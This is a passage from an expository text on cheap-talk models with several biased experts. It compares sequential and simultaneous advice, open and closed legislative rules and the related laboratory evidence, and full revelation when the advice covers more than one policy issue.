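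In general, the equilibrium reveals every state up to 1 − 2b₂ and hides the rest. With a bias of 1/12, the hidden range is 1/6 long, so her expected loss is

(1/6)³ / 12 = 1/2592 ≈ 0.0004.

That is 1/72 of her loss with either expert alone. If damage had no upper limit, she would learn it exactly. Miura attributes to Krishna and Morgan the result that, on an unbounded line, the self-serving test supports full revelation when the experts have opposing biases.

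She also reacts much less to small disagreements than she does when the reports are simultaneous. If the assessor says 0.5 and the roofer says 0.501, she replaces half the roof, whereas with slips of paper she had to choose an amount about a sixth of the roof away from both figures. She always follows one man's advice, and it is quite reasonable for her to believe that the roofer has exaggerated slightly.

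Her belief when she sides with the roofer is harder to defend. If the assessor says 0.45 and the roofer says 0.617, she must think that 0.617 of the roof is damaged. But a roofer who had seen that much damage would have asked for 0.7, his ideal, and she would have agreed. He asks for 0.617 only when the damage is between 0.45 and about 0.533. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not require her to work this out, but if she did, she would replace about half the roof, and the assessor could then gain from his small lie.

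### Who should have the last word

The hidden range in this equilibrium depends only on the bias of the sender who speaks last. Even an assessor who wanted no repair at all would tell the truth, since any lie would lead to a bigger repair. If the roofer speaks first, the assessor checks him, and the hidden range moves to the bottom of the scale, with a length of twice the assessor's bias.

| First speaker | Last speaker | Damage she learns exactly | Her expected loss |
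|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor, −1/12 | Roofer, 1/12 | below 5/6 | 0.0004 |
| Assessor, −1/12 | Roofer, 0.3 | below 0.4 | 0.018 |
| Roofer, 0.3 | Assessor, −1/12 | above 1/6 | 0.0004 |
| Assessor, −0.3 | Roofer, 0.3 | below 0.4 | 0.018 |

In these equilibria, she should have the less biased expert speak last. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, either expert alone would tell her nothing, and her loss would be 0.083. Together they reveal the exact share whenever it is below 0.4, because each has a reason to object to the other's lies.

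The method stops working when the last speaker's bias reaches 1/2. Krishna and Morgan call an expert with a bias of at least that size an *extremist*. An extremist roofer would rather replace the whole roof than the damaged share, however small, and an extremist assessor would rather replace nothing.

Two extremists convey no information. If the assessor speaks first, the roofer will reply with whatever gets him the biggest job, regardless of what he has seen. The assessor can predict this, so he will say whatever leads to the smallest job after the roofer's reply, also regardless of what he has seen, and she learns nothing from either of them.

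If only one of the senders is an extremist, the order matters. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting both has no benefit when the extremist speaks last. If an assessor with a bias of −1/12 speaks first and an extremist roofer second, the decision maker does no better than with the assessor alone, and her loss is 0.028. If the roofer speaks first, her loss can fall to 0.0004.

### A right of reply

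The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), also considers a longer debate in which the first sender may rebut the second. When the senders have opposing biases, this extra turn makes full revelation possible.

The assessor can expose the roofer's lies when the damage is heavy, and the roofer can expose the assessor's when it is light. A third turn lets the homeowner use whichever check works for the actual level of damage. If the senders' biases are 1/12 and −1/12, she could arrange the debate as follows.

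1. The assessor speaks first. If less than half the roof is damaged, he gives the exact share. Otherwise he says only "half or more".
2. If he gave a figure, the roofer answers, and she applies the self-serving test to the roofer's answer. She ignores any rebuttal.
3. If he said "half or more", the roofer gives a figure. She accepts any figure up to a half at once. If the roofer's figure is higher, the assessor may reply, and she follows the assessor only if he proposes at least 1/6 less than the roofer did.

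When the assessor gives a figure below a half, the roofer can always object by asking for 1/6 more, and when the roofer gives a figure above a half, the assessor can always object by asking for 1/6 less. Both requests stay within the scale, so each man reports the exact share when he has to name it.

The assessor cannot gain by choosing the wrong opening, either. Suppose 0.4 of the roof is damaged and he says "half or more". The roofer can then ask for his ideal job of 0.483, and she accepts it without a rebuttal. If 0.8 is damaged and the assessor claims 0.49, the roofer can ask for 0.883 and pass the test. In both cases the roof gets more work than if the assessor had been honest.

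Moving the dividing point away from 1/2 accommodates unequal biases. This works as long as the absolute biases sum to at most 1/2, which is also the limit for simultaneous reports without randomization.

With two roofers, allowing the first to reply to the second does not restore full revelation. If the first exaggerates slightly and the second goes along with it, the first has no wish to correct the figure when he speaks again.

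### When the experts know different things

Krishna and Morgan's homeowner thus does best with simultaneous reports or a rebuttal, if the players choose the most informative equilibrium. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li reaches a similar ranking in an example where the experts know the state perfectly but each one's bias is private. Simultaneous advice is the most efficient, followed by advice in turn, and then by a hierarchy in which the second expert can only decide whether to block the first expert's message.

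Simultaneous reports can also be better when speakers care about their reputations. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies a judge who hears two speakers and wants to tell the expert from the quack. In some cases, every truth-telling equilibrium with open, sequential reports gives the judge a lower payoff than the truth-telling equilibrium with simultaneous reports.

Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, had earlier reached the opposite ranking in a different setting, where a legislature refers a bill to two specialist committees either jointly or in sequence. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, summarizes the model as having two possible states and two experts, each of whom receives one of two possible signals about the state. The signals are imperfect and independent given the state. Sequential reporting discloses more information than simultaneous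 reporting, and whether the experts' biases are alike or opposed makes little difference.

In such a model, honest experts can disagree. Suppose the roof is either rotten or sound, and each expert's inspection independently gives the right answer three times out of four. Two honest experts will then disagree in three cases out of eight. Their disagreement is not a contradiction in the sense used so far, and the homeowner has no reason to punish anyone for it. The second expert also brings new evidence, whereas in Krishna and Morgan's model he could only confirm or dispute what his colleague already knew.

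A small example shows how speaking in turn can then help. Suppose the prior probability of rot is 0.3. The homeowner does best to replace a share of the roof equal to the probability that it is rotten. That probability is about 0.79 after two honest reports of rot, about 0.05 after two honest reports that the roof is sound, and 0.3 after one of each.

Suppose the last speaker is a roofer with a bias of 0.2 who found the roof sound, and that his colleague, who has a bias of 1/12 in either direction, reports honestly. If the colleague has reported rot, the roofer would like a job of 0.5. An honest answer leads to 0.3 and a lie to 0.79, so honesty brings him closer to what he wants. If the colleague has said "sound", the roofer would like about 0.25. An honest answer then leads to 0.05 and a lie to 0.3, so he would lie. The homeowner can therefore use the roofer's answer when the colleague has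 reported rot and ignore it otherwise.

When the experts report simultaneously, the roofer does not know which case he is in. If he found the roof sound, he thinks his colleague probably did too, so on balance he prefers to lie. She then cannot use his report alongside his colleague's, and she loses the information she would have had if the experts had spoken in turn.

The advantage depends on the size of the roofer's bias. At 0.15, he would still lie after hearing "sound". He would report honestly if he did not know his colleague's answer, so simultaneous reports would give her more information.

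## Committees advising a legislature

After hearing her experts, the homeowner can order as much work as she likes. Legislatures sometimes give up that freedom. In the US House of Representatives, a bill can reach the floor under a rule that bars amendments, so members must accept or reject the committee's version as written. This seems to favor the committee, but Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* (1989) that it can also lead to better-informed policy.

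Suppose a legislature has to decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100 million. Only two members of a committee know it. One represents the coast and wants to spend $10 million more than the right amount. The other represents an inland district and wants to spend $10 million less. They give their advice simultaneously.

Under the *open rule*, both members make recommendations and the legislature may choose any policy. Under the *closed rule*, one member makes a proposal, and the legislature must choose between that proposal and a fixed status quo. The other member can only make a speech. Suppose the coastal member makes the proposal and the status quo is to spend $50 million.

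Amounts below are in millions of dollars, and losses are squared distances on that scale. A loss of 100 here equals a loss of 0.01 on the scale used for the roof.

### The open rule

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the legislature ignores both members if they contradict each other. It then knows no more than it did at the start, so it spends 50, the average of the possible amounts.

This is enough to keep both members honest when the right amount is far from 50. If the right amount is 20, the coastal member wants to spend 30. Honesty gets him 20, which is 10 too little, and a contradiction would get him 50, which is 20 too much. The inland member, who wants to spend 10, has even less reason to provoke a contradiction.

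If the right amount is 45, however, the coastal member would like to spend 55 and prefers 50 to 45. He can get 50 by disagreeing with his colleague. He has this incentive whenever the right amount is between 30 and 50, and the inland member has the same incentive between 50 and 70. The legislature therefore learns the exact amount below 30 and above 70, and spends 50 everywhere in between. Its expected loss is 53. On a scale from 0 to 1, with biases of b and −b, this middle range has length 4b and the expected loss is 16b³/3.

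### The closed rule

Under the closed rule, the legislature keeps the status quo of 50 when the members contradict each other. The inland member can therefore block a proposal by contradicting it, and she will if she prefers 50 to the proposal. The coastal member has to take this into account, and the policy depends on the right amount as follows.

| Right amount | Spending under the closed rule |
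|---|---|
| Below 40 | 10 more than the right amount |
| 40 to 60 | 50, the status quo |
| 60 to 80 | A compromise that rises from 50 to 90 |
| Above 80 | 10 more than the right amount |

When the right amount is 20, the coastal member proposes 30, his ideal. The legislature would rather spend 20, but it prefers 30 over 50. The inland member also prefers 30 over 50 and doesn't object.

When the right amount is 65, the coastal member would like to spend 75 and the inland member 55. She prefers the status quo of 50 to 75, so the most he can propose that she will accept is 60, which is as far from her ideal as 50 is. When the right amount is 75, the same reasoning lets him propose 80. When it is above 80, the status quo is so far from what she wants that she accepts even his ideal.

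Between 40 and 60, the members and the legislature cannot agree on any change that would suit the coastal member better than 50, so the status quo stays in place.

### Two kinds of loss

The legislature's error is the amount it spends minus the right amount. The expected squared error has two parts:

expected loss = variance of the error + (average error)².

The variance of the error is the *informational loss*, which measures how badly policy follows the state. The square of the average error is the *distributional loss*, which arises when policy leans towards one of the members. A legislature that always spent 10 too much would have a distributional loss of 100 and no informational loss, because its error would never vary.

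Under the open rule the average error is zero, because the legislature can correct for any bias it knows about. Under the closed rule it knowingly spends 6 too much on average, because the rule prevents it from spending less.

| With biases of 10 and −10 | Open rule | Closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informational loss | 53 | 37 |
| Distributional loss | 0 | 36 |
| Legislature's total loss | 53 | 73 |
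| Coastal member's loss | 153 | 53 |
| Inland member's loss | 153 | 293 |

Gilligan and Krehbiel judged the closed rule more informative because its informational loss is smaller. The coastal member can use his knowledge for his own benefit over most of the range, so spending tracks the right amount more closely, though with a slight offset. With biases of 10, the legislature still does better under the open rule, because the bias towards the coast harms it more than the extra information helps.

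With larger biases, the closed rule becomes the better one. If the biases are 20 and −20, the legislature learns nothing under the open rule when the right amount is between 10 and 90, and its loss rises to 427. Under the closed rule, the loss is about 200. The two rules give the same loss at a bias of 12.5.

Under the closed rule, the three players' expected losses also no longer fall together. The inland member's expected loss is almost twice as large as under the open rule, even though policy follows the state more closely.

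### Krishna and Morgan's correction

Krishna and Morgan replied in 2001 that, with opposing biases, full efficiency is attainable under the open rule but never under the closed rule.

Under the open rule, this result is the fully revealing equilibrium described earlier for simultaneous reports. It exists here because the biases add up to 20, which is below the limit of 50, half the range. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the legislature spends 50 whenever the messages contradict each other, so a member who prefers 50 to the true amount can get it by contradicting the other member. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the legislature adjusts its response to the two messages. If the coastal member says 50 and the inland member says 45, for example, it can spend 30, which rewards neither of them for lying.

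The closed rule prevents such responses. Suppose the right amount is 45 and the legislature is meant to spend exactly that. The coastal member would have to propose 45, since the only other possible policy is 50. But if he proposed 55 instead, the legislature would have to spend either 55 or 50, and he prefers both to 45. Whatever it believed about the contradiction, it could not make him worse off. The same problem arises whenever the right amount is between 30 and 50, so every equilibrium under the closed rule involves some loss.

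Under the less restrictive *modified rule*, both members make proposals and the legislature chooses between these and the status quo. Krishna and Morgan find that this rule can also be fully efficient.

They reach a different conclusion for a homogeneous committee, whose members' interests do not conflict. The simplest example is a committee with one member. Every equilibrium is inefficient under any of the rules, but the legislature learns more under the closed rule than under the open rule. This more than makes up for policy being tilted towards the committee's interests, however far apart the committee and the legislature are. Like the homeowner with one roofer, the legislature would do better to let a single adviser decide than to rely on his report, and a closed rule partly lets him decide. If his bias is 10, the legislature's loss is 100 when he decides and 308 in the best cheap-talk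 equilibrium.

Both analyses of the open rule are mathematically correct. Both equilibria are perfect Bayesian, and the dispute is over which one to use when comparing rules. If the players reach the most informative equilibrium, the open rule is better. If the legislature reverts to its prior beliefs when the advice conflicts, a closed rule can be better, provided the biases are large enough.

Gilligan and Krehbiel's response to a contradiction is simpler than Krishna and Morgan's, because the legislature need not work out who would gain from which lie, but it isn't obviously more reasonable. If the coastal member says 20.1 and the inland member says 20, Gilligan and Krehbiel's legislature spends 50, as though it had heard nothing. Battaglini's objection to drastic responses to small disagreements applies to both threats.

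### The rules in the laboratory

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018) compared the two rules experimentally in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*. They noted that theory alone cannot settle whether restrictive rules help committees inform a legislature, and that field data rarely show what committee members privately knew.

In each round, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to two of the three people in a group. The third person chose the action. The informed pair had biases of 10 and −10 in half the treatments, and 20 and −20 in the other half. The status quo under the closed rule was 50. Everyone earned 100 points minus a fiftieth of the squared distance between the action and their own ideal, with a minimum of zero. The experimenters paid for three randomly chosen rounds out of 30.

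The four main treatments with two senders had 60 subjects each, and the computer formed new groups after every round. A baseline treatment had a single sender and an open rule. Eight variations had 233 subjects in all. In six of these, the groups stayed together for the whole session. In the other two, which used the closed rule, senders could name a range of numbers instead of a point.

The table gives average losses in Battaglini and colleagues' open-rule treatment with new groups and in the further treatments, rounded to whole numbers.

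| Treatment | Bias 10: informational | Distributional | Total | Bias 20: informational | Distributional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule, new groups | 93 | 1 | 94 | 301 | 7 | 307 |
| Closed rule, new groups, range messages | 47 | 28 | 75 | 296 | 55 | 351 |
| Open rule, fixed groups | 44 | 1 | 46 | 283 | 1 | 285 |
| Closed rule, fixed groups | 50 | 51 | 101 | 235 | 61 | 296 |
| Open rule, one sender, fixed groups | 94 | 17 | 111 | 481 | 19 | 501 |

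A receiver who ignored all advice and always chose 50 would have an expected loss of 833, so the advice helped in every treatment.

Larger biases led to worse decisions under both rules, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. In Krishna and Morgan's fully revealing equilibrium, the receiver loses nothing at either bias. The measured losses under the open rule were far from zero, and with new groups they roughly tripled when the bias doubled. They also didn't match Gilligan and Krehbiel's predictions of 53 at the lower bias and 427 at the higher one. With new groups, receivers lost more than predicted at the lower bias and less than predicted at the higher one.

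The closed rule also tilted policy towards the proposer, as predicted. The distributional loss was at most 7 in the open-rule treatments with two senders and at least 28 in the closed-rule treatments.

The evidence that the closed rule is more informative is weak. Battaglini and colleagues found no such advantage in the main comparison. But when messages could name a range, the informational loss at a bias of 10 was 47 under the closed rule and 93 under the open rule, a statistically significant difference. At a bias of 20, the two rules were almost equal, although Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria imply a large advantage for the closed rule.

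In the main treatments, the legislature's total loss was lower under the open rule when the biases were small. The same was true in the fixed groups, where the loss was 46 under the open rule and 101 under the closed rule. The closed rule with range messages had a lower total loss than the open rule, 75 against 94, but the difference was not significant. At a bias of 20, neither comparison in the table shows a significant difference between the rules. The experiment therefore does not support Gilligan and Krehbiel's case for using the closed rule when a legislature's advisers are far apart.

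Their predictions for the closed rule were much more accurate. In their equilibrium with a bias of 10, the action rises one for one with the state below 40 and between 80 and 90, stays flat between 40 and 60, and rises two for one between 60 and 80. The estimated slopes in the treatment with range messages were 0.97, 0.32 and 1.60, respectively. Krishna and Morgan's alternative equilibrium for the closed rule would bend the line at additional points, but Battaglini and colleagues found no significant bends there in the main treatments.

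### What receivers did with conflicting advice

Under the open rule, senders exaggerated in the direction of their biases, and receivers tended to average the two messages. In an appendix, Battaglini and colleagues work out how senders would exploit a receiver who always averaged. Suppose the state is 20 and the biases are 10 and −10. The first sender reports 60 and the second reports 0, so the average is 30, which is what the first sender wants. The second sender wants a lower average but cannot report less than 0. If the state is between 40 and 60, the senders report 100 and 0, and the average is always 50.

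A receiver who understood these exaggerations could undo many of them. If she heard 60 and 0, she could halve the higher figure and subtract 10 to get the true state, 20. She would fail to recover the true state only when it was between 40 and 60. Exaggeration therefore need not destroy much information, and much of the loss may come from receivers who don't correct for it.

Some receivers responded to conflicting recommendations by ignoring both, a tendency Battaglini and colleagues call the *confusion effect*. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed this response for contradictions that should never occur, but conflicting messages were routine in the laboratory. In the fixed groups with a bias of 20, the estimates imply that a typical receiver with two senders chose an action within half a point of 50 roughly one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred with a single sender. There was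 no such difference at a bias of 10. Even one time in ten is far below the prediction of Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, in which the receiver chooses 50 in four fifths of all states at a bias of 20.

Receivers also did not respond as Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium requires. For each state, Battaglini and colleagues checked whether the receivers' actions avoided the ranges that would reward either sender for lying. The actions avoided them in only about half the states, mostly those near 50. In the other states, a sender would have gained by lying if the other sender was honest.

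This may help explain why a second sender was less useful than theory suggests. With new groups in every round, receivers under the open rule did not do significantly better with two senders than with one. Part of the reason is that single senders revealed more than any equilibrium allows, as in earlier experiments. In the fixed groups with a bias of 10, the loss with one sender was 111, about a third of the 308 in the best equilibrium. A second sender significantly reduced this loss, to 46, but the improvement at a bias of 20 was not significant.

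Individual groups differed widely from those averages. Two of the six fixed groups with a bias of 10 had losses of about 6, so the receiver typically missed the state by only two or three points. One group with a bias of 20 had a loss of 26, although the average for that treatment was 285. People can come close to full revelation under the open rule, even with large opposing biases. But these groups played together for 30 rounds, so a sender may have told the truth to be believed later, a motive that neither theory includes.

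## Advice on two issues at once

The share of a roof to replace and the amount to spend on flood defences are both single numbers, but most laws settle several issues together. In the 2002 paper that set out the test for opposing biases on a line, Battaglini also proved that with a second issue and no limits on the available policies, two senders can almost always reveal the exact state, however large their biases.

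Suppose the legislature must decide on roads as well as flood defences. The state is now a pair of numbers, the right changes in the road and flood budgets. At (3, 5), the legislature should spend $3 million more on roads and $5 million more on flood defences. Negative numbers are cuts, and budgets may rise or fall by any amount. The coastal and inland members both know the pair and report simultaneously. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the policy and that player's ideal, calculated by adding the squared differences on the two issues.

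### One member for each issue

In the simplest case, the coastal member wants to spend 2 more than the right amount on flood defences but agrees with the legislature about roads. The inland member wants to spend 2 more than the right amount on roads but agrees with the legislature about flood defences. The legislature can follow the coastal member's advice on roads and the inland member's advice on flood defences, and ignore everything else they say.

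At (3, 5), the coastal member would like (3, 7), but his figure for flood defences has no effect. Misstating the figure for roads would only introduce an error on an issue where he agrees with the legislature. The inland member is in the same position with the issues reversed, so both tell the truth.

The legislature thus listens to each member on the subject where that member has no bias, which may not be the subject the member prefers to discuss. A 1999 draft of Battaglini's paper opens with the 1977 debate on the US Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs. If each side was biased only on its favorite subject, then in this equilibrium the House would learn about jobs from the environmentalists and about health from the car industry.

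### When both members are biased on both issues

Now suppose the coastal member wants 1 less than the right amount for roads and 1 more for flood defences, while the inland member wants 1 more for each. Their biases are the vectors x₁ = (−1, 1) and x₂ = (1, 1), so the legislature cannot simply follow either member on either issue.

But each member agrees with the legislature about something. The coastal member wants to move money from roads to flood defences without changing the total. The inland member wants a higher total but the same gap between the two budgets. So the legislature asks the coastal member what the total should be and the inland member what the gap should be.

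The same method works for other biases. The inner product of two vectors, written a · b, is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If the state is θ, sender 1 reports m₁ = x₂ · θ and sender 2 reports m₂ = x₁ · θ. The receiver then chooses the policy y that solves

x₂ · y = m₁ and x₁ · y = m₂.

At (3, 5), the honest reports are a total of 3 + 5 = 8 and a gap of −3 + 5 = 2. Only the policy (3, 5) matches both. The coastal member's ideal is (2, 6) and the inland member's is (4, 6). The table gives their distances from the policy that results from various reports.

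| Coastal report (total) | Inland report (gap) | Policy | Coastal member's distance from ideal | Inland member's distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | (3, 5) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | (4, 6) | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | (2, 4) | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 4 | (2, 6) | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | (4, 4) | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | (3, 6) | 1 | 1 |

If the coastal member says 10 instead of 8, the policy becomes (4, 6) and his distance from his ideal rises from 1.41 to 2. Saying 6 is just as bad for him. He would gain if the gap were wider, but only the inland member's report affects the gap.

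This holds for every lie and every size of bias. Sender 2's report determines how far the policy goes in the direction of sender 1's bias. Sender 1 can therefore only move the policy by some vector z at right angles to x₁, and by Pythagoras' theorem his loss becomes

|x₁|² + |z|².

If he reports honestly, z is zero and his loss is |x₁|², the smallest he can reach. If his bias were (−10, 10), an honest report would give him a loss of 200 instead of 2, but saying 10 instead of 8 would still add 2 to that loss.

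The biases in this example are at right angles, but they don't have to be. Suppose the coastal member's bias is (0, 1) and the inland member's is still (1, 1). The coastal member again reports the total, and the inland member now reports the right amount for flood defences. She would like to spend more on them but has no reason to exaggerate, because his report fixes the total at 8 and each extra million for flood defences would come out of the road budget, where she also wants more.

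Quadratic losses keep the arithmetic simple, but the argument requires only that a sender's preferences be smooth and strictly concave. The policies that sender 1 likes at least as much as the correct one then form a rounded region with the correct policy on its edge. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, describe sender 2's message as a line through the true state, with everything sender 1 would prefer on one side. A larger bias in the same direction makes the region bigger, but the line still touches it only at the true state.

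Two senders are still enough when there are more than two issues. Each reports how far the state lies in the direction of the other's bias, and either can supply the remaining information, on which neither is biased.

### Why no pair of reports is a contradiction

In the example, any two numbers are the total and the gap of exactly one state. If the reports are 10 and 2, the legislature concludes that the state is (4, 6), whether or not both members are honest. Because no pair of messages is impossible, the legislature needs no off-path beliefs or punishment actions. A member who lies is worse off because the legislature believes him and moves the policy in a direction he doesn't want.

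Messages can look inconsistent without contradicting each other. Vespa and Wilson also describe a version where each sender recommends a complete policy and exaggerates. At (3, 5), the coastal member might recommend (0, 8) and the inland member (10, 12). The legislature takes the total of 8 from the coastal member and the gap of 2 from the inland member, and recovers (3, 5). The coastal member's exaggeration changes only the gap in his recommendation, and the inland member's changes only the total in hers, so neither affects the result.

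A small change in the reports' total also changes the policy only slightly, so the objection to drastic responses doesn't apply here.

### What the legislature must know about the biases

To choose the right questions, the legislature must know the direction of each member's bias but not its length. If the coastal member's bias were (−10, 10), the legislature could still ask him for the total and the inland member for the gap. Battaglini therefore concludes that the distance between the players' ideal points is not what matters. The members must also know the directions on which the questions depend, but they need not know everything about each other's preferences.

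If the legislature is wrong about the direction of a member's bias, it can choose a policy far from the one it wants. Suppose it thinks the coastal member's bias is (−1, 1), but it is really (−1, 2). He now wants a higher total as well as a wider gap. At (3, 5), his best report is 9 instead of the true total, 8, and the outcome is (3.5, 5.5). If his true bias were (−10, 20), he would report 18, and the outcome would be (8, 10). A long bias is therefore harmless only if the legislature has its direction exactly right. The legislature would not notice its mistake, because honest members would also report 18 and 2 if the state were (8, 10).

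Battaglini used the result to defend informational theories of legislatures, which hold that committees exist to supply expertise. Keith Krehbiel had argued that more extreme committees should be less informative, but some empirical work found that many committees were far from representative of their chamber. Battaglini replied that members with extreme views can still be informative if their conflicts with the legislature lie in different directions. In the draft, he recommends that empirical researchers look for such differences instead of measuring only how far committees' views are from those of the full chamber. He also warns that a committee whose proposals always pass may look dominant when the legislature has given it only the question on which it has no reason to lie. His argument makes the evidence compatible with the informational theory, but does not show that real committees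 work this way.

### When the biases lie on one line

The method fails if both biases lie on the same line through the origin, whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. If they are (1, 1) and (2, 2), one member reports the total and the other reports twice the total, so the legislature learns nothing about the gap. Two vectors chosen at random would almost never lie on the same line, and in this sense full revelation is *generically* possible.

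It can still be fragile when the biases are nearly aligned, as with (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). At (3, 5), the honest reports are 3.05 and 3, and the legislature finds the flood figure by multiplying their difference by 100. If one member misread the state and reported 3.06 instead of 3.05, the legislature would spend 6 on flood defences instead of 5.

When the two biases lie along the same line, the legislature can use the methods for a single number. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is always possible if both biases point the same way. With biases of (1, 1) and (2, 2), each member can recommend a complete policy, and the legislature can choose the one with the lower total, as the homeowner acted on the lower of two roofers' reports. If the biases point in opposite directions, the legislature must punish contradictions, as the homeowner did with the roofer and the assessor.

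Limits on policy can make contradictions possible again even when the biases are not aligned. If the legislature could not cut the road budget, for example, a total of 2 and a gap of 8 would contradict each other, because they imply a road budget change of −3.

### Collusion and speaking in turn

The last row of the table shows that the two members could both gain by lying together. If he says 9 and she says 3, the policy is (3, 6), which is closer to each member's ideal than the policy they would get by telling the truth. The legislature would not detect the lies. The equilibrium is therefore not collusion-proof by Lu's standard.

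Battaglini calls it collusion-proof in a weaker sense, because the members could not trust each other to keep an agreement to lie. If she says 3, he does better by returning to his honest report of 8. The policy is then (2.5, 5.5), which is closer to his ideal than (3, 6) and further from hers than (3, 5). With quadratic losses, honest reporting is the only pair of strategies from which neither member would depart, given how the legislature responds, so the two would need an enforceable agreement to gain from lying.

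Members still report honestly when they speak in turn if their biases are at right angles, because each member's best report is then honest whatever the other says. At other angles, speaking in turn can lead to dishonest reports. If the biases are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coastal member speaks first and gives the total as 9 instead of 8, the inland member's best reply is to report 5.5 for flood defences. The policy becomes (3.5, 5.5), which both members prefer to the correct one.

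### One strongly biased adviser

Each member agrees with the legislature about something, and one member alone can sometimes reveal at least that much. Suppose the inland member is the only adviser, the right amounts for roads and flood defences are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants b more than the right amount for each.

Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, describe an equilibrium for this case in which she reveals the exact gap, λ, and the legislature chooses (1 − λ)/2 for roads and (1 + λ)/2 for flood defences. The total is 1 whatever she says, so she cannot raise it and has no reason to misstate the gap. The legislature's expected loss is 1/12, compared with 1/6 under babbling, however large b is.

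This works only because the legislature learns nothing about the average total from the gap. If wide gaps usually went with high totals, the legislature would spend more when told that the gap was wide, so she would exaggerate it. Suppose b is 10 and honesty would lead to exactly the right policy. A lie that raised the total by 0.1 would benefit her even if it made the gap wrong by 1, because her loss would fall from 200 to about 198.5. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, call such side effects "cross-issue spillovers".

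Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, show that these side effects limit what a single sender can convey. If we graph the total the legislature would expect after learning each possible gap, and the curve crosses the average total k times, then a sufficiently biased sender can induce at most k different policies, apart from policies that occur with negligible probability. Levy and Razin (2007) prove this for a broad family of preferences in the *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"*. If the expected total rises steadily with the gap, the curve crosses once, and the sender conveys almost nothing.

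Even the favorable example depends on symmetry. If the inland member cared slightly more about roads than about flood defences, she would want to raise a total that gave roads more weight. Learning the gap would then change the expected value of that total, because a wider gap means less spending on roads. Levy and Razin find that if her bias were large enough, she could not reveal anything.

Their working paper concludes that all informative equilibria with a very biased single sender depend on coincidences of this sort. The published abstract claims only that communication is bounded. Ambrus and Takahashi describe the published result as showing that the best equilibrium approaches babbling in a range of cases that small changes to the model do not eliminate. This is weaker than saying that it almost always approaches babbling.

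A moderately biased sender may still gain from discussing both issues together. With biases of 0.4 and 0.3, she could say nothing credible about either issue on its own, since both biases exceed 1/4. But Levy and Razin find an equilibrium in which she sends one of two messages, roughly indicating which issue needs more money. Each message is credible because she must accept a low figure on one issue to get a high one on the other.

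A second sender removes the side effects that limit what a strongly biased sender can communicate. When the coastal member reports the total, the inland member's statement about the gap cannot change what the legislature believes about the total. Levy and Razin point out that this depends on both members knowing exactly the same state.

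## Limits on the available policies

Battaglini's result for two issues assumes that each budget can rise or fall by any amount. In an example from Ambrus and Takahashi, a policymaker instead has to divide a fixed sum among education, the military and healthcare, and no amount can be negative. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Both analysts know the right division and report simultaneously.

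Suppose the sum is $100 million. A policy is then a pair of numbers giving the amounts, in millions, for education and the military. Healthcare gets the rest. Losses are again squared distances. The feasible pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), where all the money goes to healthcare, education and the military, respectively.

### Reports that exceed the budget

Without limits on spending, the policymaker could ask the left-wing analyst how much to spend on the military and the right-wing analyst how much to spend on education, since neither is biased about the other's favourite item.

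Suppose the right amounts are 40 for education and 50 for the military, which leaves 10 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 50 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 60 for education instead of 40. The reports contradict each other because they add up to 110, which exceeds the budget of 100, so no state fits both. The method for unlimited budgets does not specify what the decision maker should do next.

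Some simple responses would encourage lying. Suppose she ignores both analysts when their figures exceed the budget, and gives a third of the money to each item. If education and the military should each get 20, and the right-wing analyst wants 20 more for the military, his loss is 400 when he reports honestly. If he instead claims that education needs 90, the figures total 110, so she spends about 33 on each item and his loss falls to about 222.

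She can prevent this by giving everything to healthcare after a contradiction. The left-wing analyst then gets no education spending and the right-wing analyst gets no military spending, so neither can gain, however large his bias. Full revelation is therefore still possible in this example, but it now requires a punishment, which is drastic if the figures add up to 101.

### When a safe response exists

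Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition extends the test for a roofer and an assessor, with discs in place of ranges when there are two issues. Suppose the senders report m₁ and m₂, and their bias vectors are x₁ and x₂. If m₂ is true, the policies that would reward sender 1 for lying fill a disc of radius |x₁| around his ideal, m₂ + x₁. If m₁ is true, the policies that would reward sender 2 fill a disc of radius |x₂| around m₁ + x₂. The receiver needs a feasible policy y outside both discs:

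|y − (m₂ + x₁)| ≥ |x₁| and |y − (m₁ + x₂)| ≥ |x₂|.

If the senders don't randomize, full revelation is possible unless the two discs cover every feasible policy for some pair of reports. Lengthening a bias without changing its direction can make full revelation harder but never easier, because the larger disc contains the smaller one.

The condition can fail if the right-wing analyst wants to take the extra military money from education instead of healthcare. Suppose each analyst wants to raise his favourite item by 70, so the biases are (70, 0) and (−70, 70). The left-wing analyst says the whole budget should go to education, and the right-wing analyst says half should go to the military and half to healthcare.

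If the left-wing analyst is honest, the right-wing analyst would gain from any policy except spending everything on education, so only that response would deter him from lying. But if the right-wing analyst is honest, the left-wing analyst's ideal is (70, 50). Spending everything on education is 58 away from that ideal, while the honest outcome, (0, 50), is 70 away. The left-wing analyst would then gain by lying, so no response deters both analysts.

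With smaller biases, the same two analysts can reveal everything. The greatest distance between two states in the budget triangle is about 141, from all education to all military. Full revelation is certainly possible if the lengths of the biases add up to at most half that distance, about 70. These analysts meet that condition if each wants to raise his item by 29 or less.

### A round island and a square one

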